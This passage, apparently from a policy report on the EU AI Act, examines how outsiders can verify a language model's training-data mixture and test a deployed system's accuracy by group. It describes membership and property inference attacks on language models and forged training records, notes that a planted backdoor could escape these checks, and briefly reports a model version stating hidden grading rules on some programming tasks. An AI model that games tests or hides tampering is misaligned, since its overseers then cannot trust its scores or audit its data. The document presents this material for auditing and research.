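Web text dominates most corpora, which makes even the best of these results look better than they are. OLMo 2's pretraining data were 95.5% web text, so a guess of "all web" would have been only 0.045 from the truth, while the method's estimate was 0.11 away. The estimates for small categories, which matter most for coverage, were poor. For OLMo 3, the method's estimate was 8.3% for Wikipedia, when the true share was 0.04%, and 3.4% for books, when the true share was 12.6%.

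The method also assumes that a model's output has roughly the same mix of text as its pretraining data. When prompts asked for explanatory text, the overlap with OLMo 1B's true mixture fell from 94% to 23%. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training may also distort the output. Almost every commercial model has had such training, but the tests covered open models with documented pretraining data.

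An outsider with a model's weights might be able to learn more about its training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the mixture of data used to fine-tune a model from its weights before and after fine-tuning. The method moves step by step from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones, and at each step calculates how training on examples from each category would change the weights. Categories whose examples push the weights more strongly towards the fine-tuned model get larger estimated shares.

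The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Guessing equal shares would have given an average error of 15.4 points. The method needs examples from the same source as the hidden data. It also needs an earlier version of the model, and the only one a pretrained model has is its random starting weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts pretraining mixtures from weights alone, but only for models of at most 150,000 parameters and mixtures of three known sources.

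Property inference means estimating a single trait of a training set, such as the share of patients who are women. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) showed that outsiders can do this with fine-tuned language models. In one approach, they generate many texts from the model and count how often the trait appears. In another, they train models on datasets with known shares and learn how word frequencies in the output vary with the share.

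*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that alignment training, which developers use to make a model safer and more helpful, protects against attempts to infer properties of its training data. The same training also makes an auditor's estimate of the data less reliable.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a test of whether a developer trained on a particular document. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the document, and usually compares it with the probability assigned by a reference model that never trained on that document. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random training document gets a higher score than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

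In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether earlier tests had failed only because they used too little compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. It did not rise steadily with model size, and the largest model scored 0.55. When a model with 44 million parameters made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

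Banaei and colleagues ran the test under better conditions than any outsider would have. They re-ran a 50-billion-token official training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents. For documents the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.77. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught 3.8% of the seen ones, and a refined score caught 8.8%.

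Suppose a tester applies the 3.8% version to 10,000 Portuguese pages, 100 of which are in the corpus. It would flag about 4 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 96% of the flagged pages would be false alarms. Near-duplicates add to the problem because, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out, a page outside the corpus may largely repeat one that is in it.

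Testing a whole collection is far more effective, because the small signals from each document add up. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires comparable documents that were certainly not in the model's training data, and a reference model almost identical to the one under test. With only an earlier published version of the model as the reference, the tester needed 87 pairs.

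An outsider could sometimes show that a corpus includes a certain archive of Portuguese job advertisements, which is useful evidence of coverage but would not establish the archive's share of the corpus. Failing to detect the archive would prove little. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds that such tests are markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones.

### Different data, same weights

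Even with better inference methods, an outsider could not always work out the training data from the model, because different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose the CV-screening company trains a simple formula that predicts interviews from years of experience. If someone replaced every German application with a Portuguese one that had the same experience and outcome, training would produce exactly the same weights, so nobody could tell from the model which country the applicants came from.

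Even data that differ in ways the model uses can have nearly the same effect on it. Developers train a neural network in small steps, each of which changes the weights slightly to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. Two different batches can produce almost the same change. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed how a developer could keep the recorded weights from each step but replace the recorded batches with others. The record would then appear to prove that the developer had trained on the substitute data.

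Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how convincing such forgeries are. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so a verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. The existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a verifier would notice by recomputing the steps. Exact forgeries exist in theory, at least for batches of arbitrary numbers. Finding one that consists of valid examples, such as real images, is much harder, and Suliman and colleagues suspect it may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that a randomly chosen substitute would almost never work, so a forger has to engineer one.

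These results are reassuring only for a verifier who has the developer's record of batches and intermediate weights. A verifier with only the final weights has no training steps to recompute. Estimates of the data mixture may make a developer's account implausible, but they can't identify one dataset as the true one.

### Committing to the data in advance

A cooperative developer can overcome much of this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol based on hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string.

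The developer hashes every document in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number, the seed. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the documents. If the developer later swapped even one document, the seed would change, and the new order wouldn't match the training record. The developer also can't choose convenient starting weights or arrange the documents to imitate another dataset.

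During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and lists the documents used in each interval. A model fits documents it has just trained on slightly better than comparable new ones, so the verifier checks whether the saved weights show this advantage for the listed documents. If they do not, the list is suspect, and the verifier can then repeat the training for that interval and compare the results.

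Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and examined the memorisation effect in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Checking 1% of the documents in each interval took about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training, not counting any retraining. The checks detected several kinds of fake record, including one that joined two separate training runs.

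The protocol's checks do not reliably detect a modest amount of secret extra data within a few intervals. This is a serious gap for someone looking for copyrighted books or a planted backdoor, but it hardly matters for representativeness, because a small addition barely changes the proportions. For a commercial model, a more important limit is that the protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training. Developers do much of their later training this way, and later training can shift a model's opinions.

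The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning when the weights are secret. The provider publishes hashes of the model's state at the boundaries of many small blocks of computation. The customer then picks blocks at random, and a protected processor recomputes them without revealing the model.

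If a provider cheated in a share c of the blocks and the customer checked m of them, the chance of catching the provider would be about 1 − (1 − c)^m. With 300 checks, the chance is 95% if the provider cheated in 1% of the blocks, but only 3% if it cheated in one block out of 10,000. Here too, large departures from the declared data are much easier to catch than small ones.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

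A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea in the 1980s. In principle, a developer could use such a proof to show that running a particular training program on a dataset with a published hash produced the model, while keeping the data and the weights secret.

Proving each training step takes far too long for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

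Liang and colleagues' method lets a developer prove how well a model scores on test texts that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it cannot tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof can cover the gap in performance between two groups, but it does not involve the training data.

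Secure hardware can support a claim about the training itself with fewer resources. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends from ordinary processors to the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers use to train models.

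*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside the protected area as often impractical on the more common processors. It proposes that a protected processor keep the model and the random numbers, hand the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics chip, and recompute random parts of those calculations as a check.

Hardware attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, whose keys the signature relies on, whereas a cryptographic proof depends on mathematics. Attestation could still help outsiders judge whether a corpus is representative. An attested program could read a private corpus, count the documents in each language, publish only the totals and the corpus's hash, and then train the model. Outsiders would learn the proportions without seeing any text, and could examine the counting program.

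### Checking proportions with an untrusted prover

A developer that knows its corpus could also help an outsider check the corpus's statistics from a small sample, even if the outsider doesn't trust the developer. Chiesa and Gur introduced this approach, called interactive proofs for distributions, in 2018. The verifier (here, the outsider) draws random records and questions a prover (the developer) who knows the whole distribution and may lie. A good protocol convinces the verifier when the claim is true and usually leaves the verifier unconvinced when it is false, whatever the prover answers.

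*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) summarises how much a prover can reduce the number of records a verifier needs. Without a prover, estimating how far the proportions of a corpus with N categories are from equal shares takes on the order of N records, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a prover, it takes about √N in a 2022 protocol by Herman and Rothblum. The same reduction applies to estimating entropy or the number of categories that appear at all, which is close to coverage.

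For 10,000 categories, this is roughly the difference between 10,000 records and 100, before multiplying by constants that depend on the required accuracy. The reduction applies to tests that tolerate small mismatches, as "sufficiently representative" seems to require.

The prover cannot reduce the number of records needed to check the simpler claim that the shares are exactly equal. An honest prover's answers would depend only on the equal shares, which the verifier already knows, so the verifier could work out the answers alone. A protocol that needed fewer records than direct testing would therefore give a direct test that also needed fewer, but statisticians have proved that any direct test needs at least about √N records. The same argument applies to an exact match with any other stated target.

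Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, found that the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from equal shares, is much easier to check. A verifier needs only a fixed number of records to confirm it, however many categories there are. In one such protocol, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the prover the category of a random record from the corpus or a category picked with every category equally likely. The prover then guesses which it was.

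If the corpus has equal shares, the prover will be right half the time. If its distance from equal shares is d, the prover can be right a fraction (1 + d)/2 of the time, or 75% when d is 0.5. A few dozen rounds are enough to tell 75% from 50%.

This result would help a critic who knows the corpus and wants to show that it is unbalanced more than it would help a developer who has to show that it is balanced. Canonne and colleagues have in mind two data sellers who might want to convince a buyer that their datasets differ, because the buyer hopes to combine them into a more representative training set.

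In all these protocols, the verifier needs some random records that it can trust. Canonne and colleagues note that the earlier protocols also leak enough for the verifier to learn how many categories have each frequency. A regulator might be allowed to know this, but a developer would not want its competitors to know it.

### From a proven corpus to a represented population

Suppose a developer does everything these methods allow. It puts its documents in a Merkle tree, which Choi and colleagues suggest for revealing only part of a dataset. The developer hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that a document was in the corpus, it reveals the document and one hash from each level, about 30 hashes for a billion documents. An authority could pick 4,000 positions at random, receive the documents there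 and classify them. A proof of training would connect the published hash to the model.

The authority could then confirm that 2.3% of the documents were in Portuguese, to within about half a percentage point. It would still need a target to compare this with, and the developer of a general-purpose model has no single target to offer. The sample would also have a 67% chance of containing nothing from a group that wrote one document in 10,000, so the authority could learn little from it about small groups. The hashes cover only what is in the files, so if a page does not show whether a nurse or a hospital's marketing department wrote it, the authority cannot find out by verifying the page.

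The developer also filters the corpus before it publishes the hash. If a word list removed many documents in African American Language, the corpus would still pass every check described here, as long as the developer reported the final version truthfully. To cover filtering, the developer would also have to commit to the unfiltered crawl and prove that it applied the stated filters. An outsider could then measure what the filters removed from each group.

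Even an unfiltered crawl contains only what people put online and the crawler found. An authority needs figures from outside the corpus, such as survey data on who writes online and in which language, to judge whether the crawl represents the people on whom a provider will use the system.

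## Can testing the model replace testing its data?

An authority that cannot judge a pretraining corpus could test the finished system instead. The provider would measure the system's error on each relevant group, using test cases that represent the target population, and each group's error would have to stay below a stated limit. This is group adequacy with no separate condition on the composition of the training data. The CV-screening company would have to show that its tool is wrong about at most 15% of applicants in each of its three countries. The same test would apply whether the company had trained the tool on 300,000 applications or had only written instructions for a licensed model.

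This rule suits pretrained models because the tester only needs to run the tool, so the model's developer can keep its corpus and weights secret. The test has one target population because the tool has one intended purpose, even though the corpus may serve thousands. The result also reflects filters, later training and the company's instructions, which counting documents would not measure. A test set is also small enough for an auditor to read in full. A company can draw 1,000 applications at random from those its customers receive in a month, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might have written.

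### Article 15 and the test set

Part of this rule is already in the Act. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The duty applies however the provider built the system. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Commission told the standards bodies to read "accuracy" as the capability to perform the system's task, and distinguished this from statistical accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

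Unlike Article 15, the documentation rules mention groups. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* page, providers must state the accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used, describe the test data and include dated, signed test reports. Providers must therefore report group figures, but Annex IV does not explicitly require a minimum accuracy for each group. A provider could report an error rate of 8% for men and 25% for women and argue that the overall level is appropriate.

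An authority also cannot drop the tests of training data, because Article 10(3) covers training, validation and test sets. For a provider that trains a model, testing the model's performance could replace testing the composition of its training data only if a standard or a court interpreted "sufficiently representative" as group adequacy. For a provider that only writes instructions for a model, Article 10(6), on the narrow reading, already limits the requirement to test data.

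If only the model is tested, and not its training data, the test set has to meet the whole demand for representativeness. If the company tests its tool only on office workers from Lisbon, an error of 10% is no evidence of how well the tool works for nurses in Porto, and there is no count of the training data to expose the gap. Even a random sample of this year's applications supports a claim about next year's only if applicants and recruiters stay much the same.

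### Choices behind an accuracy figure

A measured error depends on several decisions the provider makes, even though it looks objective. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines these decisions using the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

Testers first have to choose a metric. One melanoma app claimed an accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no" could score about as well. That program's recall, the share of melanomas it finds, would be zero. A score that combines several metrics can hide differences in recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (another name for PPV). A CV tool with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% recall and 90% precision, although the second misses four times as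 many suitable applicants.

The provider also chooses the test set. Developers usually split their data so that the training and test sets have, say, the same proportions of men and women, but they can rarely do this for every combination of characteristics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that when the data include several photographs of each patient, it may be better to split by patient, because the aim is to predict performance on new patients. The CV-screening company should likewise split by applicant, since the same person may send one CV to ten employers.

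Bootstrapping, the most common way to estimate uncertainty, draws many new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and records how much the accuracy varies. This captures chance variation between cases but not a mistake about where the cases came from, so for the Lisbon test set it would give a narrow range around the wrong accuracy figure.

The last decision is what performance threshold the system must meet. Providers often compare a system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one. A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients may need to beat dermatologists, while one that supports family doctors may not need to. For the CV tool, the comparison doesn't work if the test labels are recruiters' decisions, because the recruiters then agree with the labels by definition.

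Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses. That is a good argument against setting one threshold for every system, but a provider could still be required to set its metrics, groups and limits before it runs the test. Otherwise it could choose whichever combination its tool passes.

### How many test cases each group needs

Suppose a tool is right about a share a of a group, and a tester wants to estimate a to within a margin m at 95% confidence. The standard error of a share measured on n random cases is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the margin is 1.96 times that, so

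n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within 3 points takes about 384 cases (3.84 × 0.09/0.0009). The formula does not include the size of the group, so a small group needs as many cases as a large one. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 38,400 people to include an expected 384 from the group. A sample of that size would fall short about half the time, and being 95% sure of reaching 384 takes about 42,000 people.

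Oversampling avoids most of this work. The tester draws 384 cases at random from inside the group and another 384 from everyone else. Suppose that the tool is right about 70% of the first set and 90% of the second. The raw average, 80%, describes no real population, but the tester can weight each result by its group's population share:

overall accuracy = 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.8%

With 768 cases, the tester has estimated the overall accuracy to within about 3 points and the group's accuracy to within about 4.6 points. The group's margin is wider because its accuracy, 70%, is closer to 50%.

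A good test set therefore deliberately departs from the population's proportions. In this one, half the cases come from 1% of the population, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.49. A rule that test data must match the target population's proportions would forbid it. For a test set, "representative" should instead mean that cases are selected at random within each group and that each group's share of the population is known, so that results can be weighted by it.

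Oversampling works only if the tester can find the group's members in advance. This is easy for Portuguese applicants, but for an ethnic minority that CVs do not identify, the company might have to ask tens of thousands of applicants about their origin to find 384 members.

Showing that a tool meets a limit can take many more cases than estimating its accuracy. Suppose the company must show that the tool's error rate is below 15% in each country, with at most a 5% risk that a tool exactly at the limit passes. The table gives the number of cases the company needs for an 80% chance of showing this, using the error rates from the earlier example.

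| Country | True error | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | about 280 |
| Poland | 13% | about 1,900 |
| Portugal | 14% | about 7,700 |

If a regulator spared providers this effort by accepting the measured error rate as the true one, a tool that is really wrong 16% of the time would have about a 30% chance of passing a test with 384 cases.

A tester also needs more cases to measure other metrics or test finer groups. Estimating a false negative rate of 30% to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 suitable applicants. If only 30% of Portuguese applicants are suitable, the tester must test about 3,000 of them. Testing 384 cases for each of the company's 1,200 combinations of country, sex, age and occupation would take 460,800 cases, more than its entire dataset.

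### Test questions that the model has already seen

A test measures ability only if the model has not learned the answers. Language models train on so much text that this is hard to guarantee. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways published test questions get into training data. Crawlers copy the files, blog posts discuss the solutions, fine-tuning datasets include similar questions, and some developers add test questions on purpose.

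*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are pretrained models without further training, on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued with other questions from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers.

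When the researchers counted every such question as wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The adjustment is rough because it penalises a model for questions it might have solved anyway and misses questions that the model learned but can't recite.

Experiments that deliberately train models on test questions measure the effect more cleanly. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had fine-tuned on test questions. After a correction for differences in difficulty, these models were about 19 percentage points more accurate on the original questions than on reworded versions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that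 adding the test questions to a fine-tuning set raised a small model's scores by 10.8 points on average across six benchmarks.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models on the original and the reworded questions, and the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but a legal limit applies to the score itself. If a tool is right on 80% of new cases and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score 85%.

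Trying to detect contamination does not solve the problem. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination of every type, at every stage of training and with every level of access. Xiao and Cheng's comparison, for instance, missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, though newly written questions exposed them.

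The better reply is to test on cases that nobody has published. The CV-screening company can use applications that arrived after the developer trained the model, and keep them out of its own fine-tuning data. If it runs the model on the developer's servers, its contract should forbid the developer to train on those applications. The objection applies much more strongly to the public benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that, once a benchmark is partly contaminated, most of its value for governance comes from the few questions that are still hard and unexposed. A public benchmark for CV screening would need a steady supply of new, secret cases.

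### Answers with no single right version

A recommendation to interview someone is right or wrong, even if people disagree about which. But a tool built on a language model may instead summarize each CV for the recruiter, and a CV has many good summaries. Testers often have another model grade such text. *Why machines will still not rule the world* warns that this kind of grading can reward an answer for surface features that make it look correct.

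The grader's mistakes can also create or hide differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of the tool's summaries are good in both English and Portuguese. The grader accepts 95% of the good English summaries but only 85% of the good Portuguese ones, and wrongly accepts 20% of the bad ones in each language. The measured share of good summaries will be 87.5% in English and 78.5% in Portuguese, a gap of 9 points where none exists. The company can correct for this if people grade a random sample in each language, but estimating the 85% acceptance rate to within 3 points takes about 540 good Portuguese summaries.

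Testing the decision that the text leads to is often easier. One recruiter could read the full CV and another only the summary, and the company could record how often they agree in each country. Two recruiters who both read the full CV would also disagree sometimes, so their rate of agreement is the standard to aim for. The Commission's broad meaning of accuracy allows such a test, and high-risk uses usually involve a decision about a person. The test would not work for a general chatbot, which has no fixed decision to check.

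### Groups that nobody thought to test

Group figures cover only the groups that the provider listed. If 5% of Portuguese applicants were returning from long parental leave, a tool could be right about only 40% of them and still be right about 90% of Portuguese applicants overall, as long as it was right about 92.6% of the rest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also mention less obvious categories, such as photographs from different devices or cases that are harder to predict.

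A random sample still includes returning parents, and an auditor can discover the problem by reading the errors. In a test with 384 Portuguese applicants, the tool would make about 38 mistakes, 11 or 12 of them on returning parents. An auditor who noticed this pattern could test the group separately on new cases. This depends on random selection within each country. If the company had picked its test cases by hand, it might have left out every CV with a long gap.

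Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of groups. The provider trains many versions of its model, varying the data and the settings, and keeps those that are about as accurate as the best one. For each person, it then calculates

conflict ratio = smaller number of agreeing versions / number of versions

If 110 of 200 versions recommend an applicant and 90 reject her, the ratio is 0.45. A ratio close to its maximum of 0.5 means that the result depended on arbitrary choices during development, so a person should examine the case.

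In a simulation where half of the cases had unpredictable outcomes, 200 versions trained on resampled data identified those cases fairly well, whereas 10,000 versions trained on identical data missed much of the conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues kept versions up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, a wide margin, so some of the disagreement may come from worse models. The method also detects only disagreement between versions. If every version learned from the same biased labels, or from a dataset with no returning parents, all of them might reject the same people, giving a ratio of 0.

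### Changes after release

A test result applies to one version of a system at one time. Applicants may start writing their CVs differently, employers may start hiring for other jobs, and the developer of the underlying model may replace it. New versions can differ in ways that a score doesn't show. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 programming tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A company that switches to a new version therefore needs to test it on fresh cases, even if the published scores have gone up.

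Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must also actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation.

A monthly sample of 384 cases from each country would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%, but not to 89%. Estimating accuracy to within one point takes about 3,500 cases. Getting reliable labels is harder than getting enough cases, because employers rarely find out whether rejected applicants would have been suitable. If the company checks only the applicants whom the tool recommended, it will not find any false negatives. It would also need recruiters to assess a random sample of the others blind. Retraining the tool on its own recommendations without this check would be worse, because the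 labels would increasingly repeat the tool's choices, and the measured error could fall while the real error rose.

### What outputs cannot reveal about the data

Because different datasets can produce exactly the same model, no test of outputs can establish who was in the data.

Output tests are also weak at identifying why a tool fails. They may show that the tool fails nurses in Porto, but not whether the cause is missing applications, bad labels or a badly written instruction. To repair the tool, the company has to look at its data or run further experiments. A low error also doesn't show that the tool relies on patterns that will last. In the simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the model that relied on a misleading marker would have passed a test on the source populations but failed in the target population.

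The hardest case is when excluding data does no measurable harm on the chosen tasks. The block list that reduced the amount of African American Language in the C4 corpus could be an example. A tool that ranks CVs written in standard English might be just as accurate for Black applicants with or without the deleted documents, so it would pass the test. The same model might work badly for them in a tool that reads personal letters, which the CV test does not cover.

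The exclusion may matter even if it makes no use of the model worse, depending on why the law asks for representative data. If the aim is to prevent harm to the people a system affects, as Article 10's concern with bias suggests, a company whose tool works equally well for everyone has little left to correct. But some people object to a widely used model that has learned almost nothing from their community's writing, even if it ranks their CVs correctly. To support that complaint, they need evidence about the corpus.
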